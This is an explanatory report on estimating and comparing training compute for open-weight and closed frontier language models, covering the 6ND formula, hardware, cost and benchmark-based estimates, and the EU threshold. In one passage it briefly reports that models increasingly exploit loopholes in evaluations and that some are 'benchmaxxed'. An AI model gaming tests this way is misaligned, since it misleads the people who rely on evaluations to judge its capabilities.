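# Training-compute gaps between open-weight and closed frontier models

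## Training compute and the ways to state a gap

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Developers set these numbers through training, which means running the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights a little after each batch. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it, though the developer may not have disclosed the training data or how much computation the training took. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, only through a product or a programming interface. TIME reported in 2024 that the makers of these closed models control the terms of access to prevent harmful uses. Nobody can control access this way to weights that thousands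 of people have copied. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore also, roughly, the time for which a new capability stays under its developer's control.

People usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed frontier models with test scores. The alternative is to compare what went into the models. The easiest input to count is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

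### Why compare models by compute

Benchmark scores have a maximum, so two models that both score near it can look almost equal even when one is much more capable. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research non-profit Epoch AI, includes a table of results that shows this for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and a much smaller model trained on its outputs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scores 97.3% and the smaller model scores 92.8%. On AIME, a harder competition, they score 79.8% and 55.5%.

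The choice of tests affects the measured gap even when scores are not near the maximum. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind the closed frontier on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One explanation is that developers can train for tests they can see, and the essay from Epoch AI warns that some models are "benchmaxxed", meaning tuned to particular benchmarks and weaker elsewhere. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations while taking them.

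Training compute is a physical quantity, determined by how many chips run and for how long, so it doesn't depend on which test questions are chosen, as a benchmark score does. It also has a known relation to performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports results from models trained across many orders of magnitude in size. Their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05, provided the developer splits the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%. The relation held very consistently, and it is much of the reason developers kept building larger models.

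Lawmakers also use training compute, partly because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. In its 2025 guidelines, quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but uses it because nothing more suitable is available at present. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for instance because algorithms have improved. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

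Compute is an imperfect measure of capability because it is an input. Two developers can use the same amount and produce quite different models. For example, Epoch AI's essay suggests that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A compute gap is evidence about a capability gap, but how good that evidence is must be tested empirically.

### What goes into the count

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines, tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so training runs with equal FLOP may differ in cost.

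Training has two broad phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, across a huge body of text. Post-training is all the training after that. It consists of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software reinforces whatever earned a reward. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training. However, they define the term more broadly than most, including techniques that let a finished model use more computation on each answer. That computation can raise scores considerably but doesn't add to training compute.

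Published figures for training compute conventionally cover the final training run, which produced the released weights. R&D compute is a larger total that includes all the compute a developer uses to build models, including experiments and runs that outsiders never see.

Even for a single model, what counts as training compute is partly a matter of choice. The European Commission asks developers of the largest models to include the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model), unless that data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded text, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts all 100. Developers may leave out failed experiments and, in distillation, the compute used to train the teacher, the stronger model whose outputs or token probabilities a student model learns from. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%,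 in the developer's own best judgement. A regulator and an outside researcher could therefore publish different totals for the same model without either being wrong, and a comparison between an open-weight and a closed model is reliable only to the extent that both totals count the same things.

### Where the rule C = 6ND comes from

For most language models a short formula gives the answer to within the accuracy anyone needs:

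C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples, an unnamed dense model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, has an estimated training compute of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The 6 in 6ND comes from three calculations that each take about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Nearly all the computation in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters. For each token, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product is added to a running total, which makes two operations. The forward pass, in which the model produces its prediction, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. The backward pass then calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. *TESSERA v2 (2026)*, a paper on Earth-observation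 models, breaks this down for a single layer with n parameters. Finding how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to continue the calculation in the preceding layer, takes 2n FLOP per token. Finding how the error depends on the layer's own parameters takes another 2n. The forward pass brings the total to 6n per token. Adding up the layers and multiplying by the number of tokens, D, gives 6ND.

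The rule in this form goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, who were explicit about what they dropped. Some terms are trivial, such as biases and normalisation. The one that can matter is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, because part of its cost involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text in view. They give the forward cost per token as

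2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (width)

where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. In a standard design N is 12 × (layers) × (width)², so the second term is a fraction (context length) / (12 × width) of the first. For a model of width 8,192 that reads 8,192 tokens at a time, the omitted part is a twelfth, or 8%. At a context of 131,072 tokens it would be larger than the part the formula keeps. The rule is safe for ordinary pre-training, then, and undercounts training on very long texts. (The Commission's guidelines garble this condition. They compare a twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width, and practically every language model passes that test.)

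N counts only active parameters because a mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Parameters in the other blocks aren't used for that token, so the model's total size, which is often the headline number, would overstate the compute several times over. In a dense model, every parameter is active, so the two counts are the same. D counts all tokens processed, including repeats. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer ran 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

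The formula doesn't show how a developer divides compute between N and D, and this division affects how capable the model is. The 2022 Chinchilla study estimated the best ratio of data to parameters for a fixed amount of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, recent open-weight models have used about 20 times more data per parameter than that. Developers have a good reason to do this, because a smaller model costs less to run, but some of their training compute then goes toward lowering that cost rather than increasing capability.

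### Ratios and months

The simplest way to state a gap is as a ratio on one date, which requires only two compute estimates. For example, the largest closed training run so far might have used ten times the compute of the largest open-weight run. Most people would rather have a length of time. The compute-based lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of training compute and an open-weight model reaching it.

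Getting from one to the other takes a growth rate. Suppose the compute of the largest closed runs multiplies by g every year. If the best open-weight run today is smaller by a factor R, the closed frontier stood at that level t years ago, where g multiplied by itself t times equals R. Solving for t and converting to months gives

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

with ln the natural logarithm.

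The latest published value of g is 5, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. For AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI estimates a yearly growth factor of 4.4 since 2010. The frontier figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because it rests in part on estimates for closed models whose developers disclose little.

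With g = 5, a tenfold gap is 12 × 2.30 / 1.61, or about 17 months. If frontier compute grew only threefold a year, the same tenfold gap would be about 25 months. Some other combinations, in months:

| Size of the gap | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5x | 18 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| 10x | 25 | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| 30x | 37 | 29 | 25 | 23 |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, errors in compute estimates change it fairly little. A factor-of-two error in a model's compute, which is easy to make for a closed model, shifts the lag by one doubling time, or about five months.

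The table includes slower growth rates because training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Part of the growth since 2020 has come from longer training runs, whose duration Epoch AI finds has risen about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI also argues that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money, and that frontier developers will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 divided by 1.4). A tenfold gap would then equal a lag of 22 months, so the lag would lengthen even though the ratio stayed the same. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, so growth may not slow.

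The formula also gives only a historical lag. A lag of 17 months means that closed developers reached open-weight developers' current compute level 17 months ago. How long open-weight developers will take to match today's largest closed run depends on how fast their own runs grow. If those runs grow threefold a year, they would need 25 months rather than 17.

A lag can also be measured in test scores, as the time between a closed model reaching some level of benchmark performance and an open-weight model reaching it. TIME reported that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 with a lag of about 16 months.

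### Effective compute

Neither the ratio nor the compute-based lag allows for the possibility that one side uses its compute better. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that efficiency relative to some reference method. Suppose a closed developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and an open-weight developer with 10²⁵, but the open-weight developer's methods need only half as much compute for the same result. Taking the closed developer's methods as the reference, the open-weight model has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵, and the tenfold gap in compute is a fivefold gap in effective compute. (Turning that into months takes the growth rate of effective compute, which is faster than fivefold a year as long as methods keep improving.)

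Efficiency improvements change the gap only if one side benefits more than the other. As Epoch AI points out, if both sides benefit equally from the same method, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. When an open-weight developer publishes a method, its closed competitors may well adopt it.

Effective compute is the closest of the three measures to what people want to know, but it is also the hardest to estimate. A single multiplier is a simplification, since some innovations, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, save proportionally more compute as training runs get larger. The multiplier also depends on the choice of benchmark, because efficiency is capability per FLOP and capability has to be measured on some test. When DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models, the apparent saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions,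 and several orders of magnitude on MATH.

The usual way to reduce that problem is to combine results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fits a single capability score for each model. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier on this index by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

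## Estimating compute from model size, hardware and cost

If a developer publishes a model's active parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), anyone can estimate its training compute as 6ND. Many developers of open-weight models publish both numbers, but the leading closed developers usually publish neither. Outsiders then have to rely on what they can learn about the training run, such as how many chips it used, how long it lasted or what it cost. For some models, they have only the speed and price of the finished product.

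### Counting operations for open-weight models

Llama 3.1 405B is about as easy as it gets. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The formula gives 2,430 billion operations per token for this model, and more detailed counts are slightly higher. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 2,448 billion when the model reads 4,096 tokens at a time. NVIDIA, which uses the model to benchmark its chips, gets about 9% more than the formula at 8,192 tokens. The extra operations are presumably for attention, which 6ND leaves out and which the two teams may count differently.

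DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek count 250 billion operations per token, while the formula gives 222 billion. Their count would raise the total by 13%, to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

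DeepSeek also published how long its chips ran, which allows a check by a different route:

C = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

GPUs are the chips that do most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so a training run achieves only a share of peak speed, called its utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30% to 50%.

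DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA altered to comply with regulations. The H800 has slower links to neighbouring chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't need, so the H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second should apply to it as well. At that speed, 2.664 million GPU-hours would yield 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 35% of this.

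DeepSeek's model size, token count and GPU-hours are consistent with each other, but this is a loose check. Any total between 1.8 and 3.1 million GPU-hours would have put utilisation between 30% and 50%. We could therefore detect that a developer had reported only a third of its real hours, but not that it had left out a fifth of them.

In the same check on Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware method overestimates compute by 10% to 25%, even though its inputs are public. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, which again implies 35% utilisation, but Meta measured 38% to 43% during the run. Combining the published hours with the published utilisation gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of the hours probably weren't spent on steady pre-training. Meta's paper lists more than 400 interruptions, many of them hardware faults, and the total may also include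 post-training.

For Meta's earlier Llama 3 70B, the difference was larger. Epoch AI's working notes on individual models give 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by counting operations and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from 6.4 million GPU-hours at an assumed 43% utilisation. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10²⁴. This is an odd choice, since its own documentation prefers counting whenever the details are available, precisely because the hardware method needs a guess about utilisation. (If the count is right, utilisation was only about 28%.)

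A hardware-based estimate can agree with 6ND without independently confirming it. For NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron-4 340B, 6ND gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's hardware estimate is 1.9 × 10²⁵, based on 6,144 chips, 8 seconds per batch of 9.4 million tokens, and NVIDIA's reported utilisation of 41%. But developers calculate utilisation by dividing the model's operation count by the time taken and the chips' peak speed, so multiplying it by time and peak speed mostly recovers the operation count NVIDIA started with.

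### What can go wrong

The largest errors come from setting N to a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of its active parameters. Using DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion total parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would make its training run look bigger than Llama 3.1 405B's. The possible error has grown as mixture-of-experts models have become sparser. A blog post from the data-security company Druva gives the active share as 27.6% for a Mistral model from December 2023 and 1.8% for Kimi K3, a 2026 open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Using total parameters would overstate the Mistral model's compute by a factor of 3.6 and Kimi K3's by a factor of 56.

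Number precision affects only hardware-based estimates. Epoch AI and the European Commission count every operation equally, but a chip's peak speed depends on the precision. DeepSeek ran much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, for which NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, double the 16-bit peak. If DeepSeek had published only its GPU-hours and its use of 8-bit arithmetic, an outsider assuming 40% utilisation would have estimated 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the real total, because V3's utilisation was only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. In older or less documented cases, the precision is unknown. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one GPU. Its developers didn't state the precision, which alone could change the estimate fourfold.

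D can be ambiguous too, because developers sometimes report the size of the dataset instead of the number of tokens the model processed. Yi-34B's developers wrote that they "used approximately 3T tokens", and Epoch AI's staff concluded in their notes that this probably meant tokens processed.

Some models also share part of their training. DeepSeek-V2.5 merges two models that DeepSeek developed from the same partly trained model. One was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens and the other on 10.2 trillion, but they shared the first 4.2 trillion, so Epoch AI counts 14.2 trillion in total rather than 18.4 trillion.

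Compute is hardest to estimate when a release gives no token count, because a model's size gives almost no indication of how much data it trained on. Training Kimi K3, which has about 50 billion active parameters, takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens. If Moonshot AI used about as much data as DeepSeek did for V3, the total would be 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 36 trillion tokens, it would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

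When a developer doesn't disclose the number of training tokens, the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter can give a poor estimate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies the rule to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion total parameters and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the actual 14.8 trillion. It then predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, against 2.8 million reported for the whole of training. This agreement involves a fair amount of luck. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, tabulates the compute of several small open-weight models, including three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all trained on 36 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the Chinchilla rule would give 160 billion tokens and so understate the compute by a factor of 225.

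A more recent average would be less wrong, but it would quickly go out of date. Epoch AI finds that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

### Closed models from chips and time

For closed models, the hardware formula is often the best method available. The estimator calculates GPU-hours by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, and usually has to guess at least one input or take it from press reports.

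Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The estimate is based on secondhand reports about OpenAI's hardware and the length of the run. If OpenAI used NVIDIA A100s, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, at 35% utilisation, the run would have taken about 53 million GPU-hours, for instance 25,000 chips running for three months.

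The interval is narrower than one might expect, because independent errors in a product partly cancel. Suppose an estimator might be wrong by a factor of 1.5 on the number of chips, 1.3 on duration and 1.3 on utilisation. If all three errors go the same way, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.5. If they are independent, the logarithms of the factors combine like perpendicular distances, and the typical combined error is only

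exp(√(ln²1.5 + ln²1.3 + ln²1.3)) ≈ 1.7

This works only if the inputs are independent. If the chip count and the duration come from the same leak, and that leak is wrong, both may be wrong.

Some estimates for other models also depend on the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP describes Claude 3 Opus as similar to GPT-4 in training compute. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI raised this estimate to 1.0 × 10²⁵, the figure Inflection AI had reported for the model's predecessor, because Inflection-2.5 scores higher than that model. If the GPT-4 estimate is too high, some of the others probably are too, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence of how much compute closed models used.

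Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3, 22 times the estimate for GPT-4. It based the figure on the training time, the hardware xAI had available, and statements from the company and its founder, Elon Musk. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 320 million H100-hours, or nearly four and a half months on 100,000 chips. The same chips would take six months at 30% utilisation and about three and a half months at 50%. Epoch AI rates the estimate as high-precision, and xAI has been unusually open about its hardware, but most of the evidence comes from the company itself, which has an interest in making its cluster sound large.

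### Closed models from cost

If a developer reveals what a training run cost, dividing that by the price of a GPU-hour gives the number of GPU-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, a closed model from February 2024. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Mistral spent less than €20 million, and the cloud provider Scaleway was renting out H100s for €1.90 an hour. At that price, €20 million buys 10.5 million GPU-hours, which yield 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation. Because €20 million was a ceiling, the result is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. If Mistral spent less than about €18 million, the same calculation puts the model below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

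Anthropic's comments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were vaguer, suggesting that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and records 3.4 × 10²⁵, roughly the geometric midpoint. The range is wide because both the training cost and the price of compute are uncertain. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million. The upper end is therefore plausible only if Anthropic paid well below $2 an hour or used more efficient chips.

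For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cost serves only as a cross-check. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ comes from benchmark imputation, a method of estimating compute from test scores. It is consistent with the statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost "a few $10M's to train", but so is almost any estimate between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵.

Hourly prices are uncertain even when estimates of GPU-hours are close. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 is its 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* comes within about 10% of DeepSeek's hours but puts the cost at $2.9 million, roughly half, because it assumes a lower hourly price. A developer that owns its chips may have no clear hourly price.

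It is also often unclear what a stated cost includes, while DeepSeek says that its total leaves out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. If Anthropic's "tens of millions" includes such work, the final training run for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less compute than Epoch AI estimated.

### Inferring size from speed and price

Users of a closed model can measure how fast it produces text and see its price, both of which depend partly on the model's size. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Larger models are therefore slower or more expensive to run, other things being equal.

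Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this to estimate the size of GPT-4o. At the end of 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using a model of serving costs with NVIDIA's H200 at $3 an hour, Erdil estimated that a scaled-down GPT-4 would have to be about an eighth of its original size to run comfortably at more than 100 tokens per second. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o would have about 200 billion, though he said this could easily be off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at around 60 tokens per second, and cost $15 per million tokens. Assuming that Anthropic charged well above its costs, he guessed that the model had 400 billion parameters.

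The argument that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4 is convincing, since GPT-4o was several times cheaper than GPT-4 and at least 1.8 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. How much smaller it is remains much less certain, because speed depends on a lot besides size. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical limit for DeepSeek-V3 of 67 tokens per second on servers joined by a standard network, and about 1,200 on NVIDIA's more tightly connected GB200 system. They also report that having the model draft an extra token at each step makes generation 1.8 times faster. Someone who didn't know what hardware and techniques a lab used could mistake these gains for the effect of a smaller model.

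Estimating training compute from model size adds two more unknowns. 6ND uses active parameters, whereas Erdil's estimates are for total parameters, and it also requires a token count. If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters and trained on as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, its training compute is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it is dense, or 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it is as sparse as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from test scores. Speed and price are useful for judging whether one model is much bigger than another from the same company at about the same time, but they can't determine how much compute went into training it.

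### Inferring a limit from data centres

A training run can't use more chips than the developer has, and large data centres are hard to hide. For a known type of chip, the power supply gives a rough count. Epoch AI estimates the power drawn by a training cluster as

power = number of chips × power per chip × 1.82 × 1.08

where 1.82 allows for the rest of the server and 1.08 for cooling and other overheads in a 2025 data centre. An H100 draws 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.4 kilowatts in all. Used in reverse, the formula gives about 73,000 H100s for a 100-megawatt site. Running all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation would yield 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

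This is an upper limit, and real runs can be well below it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a cluster of 24,000 GPUs but used at most 16,000 of them, so an estimate from the size of the cluster would have been 50% too high. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Developers also use the same chips for other work, such as running experiments and serving customers.

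Epoch AI mostly uses this kind of evidence to decide whether a model is above a threshold. For example, it judges that GPT-4.1's training exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP because the model performs better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then, but it doesn't estimate how much compute was used.

### Confidence labels

Epoch AI labels each entry in its database with one of three confidence levels. Since June 2024, each level has represented a 90% confidence interval, according to its *Changelog*. The last column below gives the error in months of compute-based lag, assuming frontier compute grows fivefold a year.

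| Label | 90% interval | Typical case | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x either way | developer reports the details, or only utilisation is missing | 8 months |
| Likely | within 10x | a further detail is ambiguous, such as number precision | 17 months |
| Speculative | within 31x | chips and duration are both guesses within a credible range | 26 months |

Most of the estimates in the worked examples above agreed much more closely than their confidence labels require. Counting and hardware estimates for Llama 3 70B differed by a factor of 1.6, and the other open-weight checks agreed more closely. But for a single pair of models, even a "Confident" estimate of the closed model's compute can be wrong by enough to shift the lag by 8 months, twice the four-month lag that Epoch AI finds on its capability index.

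Each label describes the least certain of three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), so a model can have a low-confidence label even when its compute is well known. Epoch AI has also described its GPT-4 estimate in different ways. The estimate is an example of "Speculative" in the documentation and is "low-precision" in the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which uses a different set of labels. The interval in the working notes, about 2.5x either way, would qualify as "Confident".

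The estimates for GLM-4, a closed model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, are more worrying. The working notes on one version calculate 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a reported 10 trillion tokens and 200 billion parameters, a size that Epoch AI took from someone else's unsourced speculation. The notes give the result a tenfold uncertainty. An earlier version of GLM-4 is listed with the same compute but labeled "high-precision", apparently because the estimate came from a parameter count and a dataset size. Anyone using these estimates should read the notes as well as the label.

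### Which recent closed models have estimates

Epoch AI's list contains 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it names another 22 that it can't confidently rule out. The closed language models from 2025 with a numerical estimate are:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence | Label in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | chips, time and company statements | high-precision |
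| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | comparison with other models | speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | test scores | low-precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | comparison with other models | speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | stated cost | low-precision |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | parameter count and dataset size | high-precision |

Only Pangu Ultra's estimate comes from counting operations, and only Grok-3's comes from hardware. GPT-4.5's is one of several conflicting estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that Opus 4 is a larger model and almost certainly had a larger training run, and that Opus 4 may be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The argument is reasonable, but each step depends on another estimate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute was itself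 inferred from test scores.

The list includes GPT-4.1, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gives no compute figure for them. Epoch AI believes all four exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, judging by their performance and the hardware their developers had. The list stops in mid-2025, so it has no entry for GPT-5, Grok 4 or any closed model released in 2026, though others may have published estimates for some of them.

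## Inferring a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores

When a developer reveals nothing useful about a model's hardware or cost, its benchmark scores still provide some evidence of its training compute, because more compute generally brings higher scores. Epoch AI used benchmark imputation, which estimates compute from such scores, to produce its figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other well-known closed models.

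### From scores to compute

Epoch AI starts with models whose training compute it knows, most of them open-weight, and collects their scores on tests such as GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It then collects scores on the same tests for the closed models whose compute it wants to estimate.

For each benchmark, it then fits a curve of score against compute. The curve is a sigmoid, an S shape that suits test scores because they can't fall much below what guessing earns or rise above 100%. In its usual form,

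score = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a is the score from guessing, b is the maximum, m is the midpoint of the climb and k is its steepness. Fitting means choosing the values that bring the curve closest to the known models. To estimate an unknown model, Epoch AI reads the curve backwards:

x = m + (1/k) × ln((score − a) / (b − score))

Suppose scores on an invented benchmark follow a logistic curve in log₁₀ of training compute, with floor a = 25%, ceiling b = 100%, midpoint m = 24 and slope k = 1.5. A score of 80% then corresponds to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a score of 90% to 1.8 × 10²⁵. Going from 60% to 62%, near the middle of the range, raises the compute estimate by only 18%, while going from 95% to 97% multiplies it by 2.3. A benchmark on which the best models score near the maximum is therefore a poor guide to their compute.

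Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from each benchmark separately and takes the median, so a single benchmark that is saturated, or that the developer trained for, has little effect on the result.

The compute estimates depend heavily on the choice of reference models. Older models needed more compute to reach a given score, so including them would lower the curves and raise the estimate for every closed model. Epoch AI therefore fits a curve to the Llama 3 models alone and keeps only reference models that score on or above it for their compute. It chose this cut-off because it expected GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to be more efficient than Llama 3.

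### The estimates and how accurate they are

Epoch AI lists seven closed models with compute imputed from benchmark scores. It also used scores, combined with hardware details, to estimate 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The last two columns of the table below apply the average error and the upper end of the 90% interval from Epoch AI's accuracy test. Table figures are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

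| Model | Imputed compute | Within 2.2x | Within 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 | 0.7–3.5 | 0.3–8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 | 0.7–3.5 | 0.3–8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 | 1.0–4.8 | 0.4–11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | 1.6–7.9 | 0.7–18 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 | 1.6–7.9 | 0.7–18 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 1.7–8.4 | 0.8–19 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 2.9–14 | 1.3–32 |

If the estimates could be off by a factor of five, only GPT-4.5 would certainly exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An average error could put Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro below it.

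Epoch AI checked the method's accuracy with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model of known compute from the data, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the removed model's compute as if the model were closed. It also removed the three Llama 3 models together, since close relatives in the reference set make the task easier.

| Model left out | Known compute | Imputed compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
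| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1x too low |
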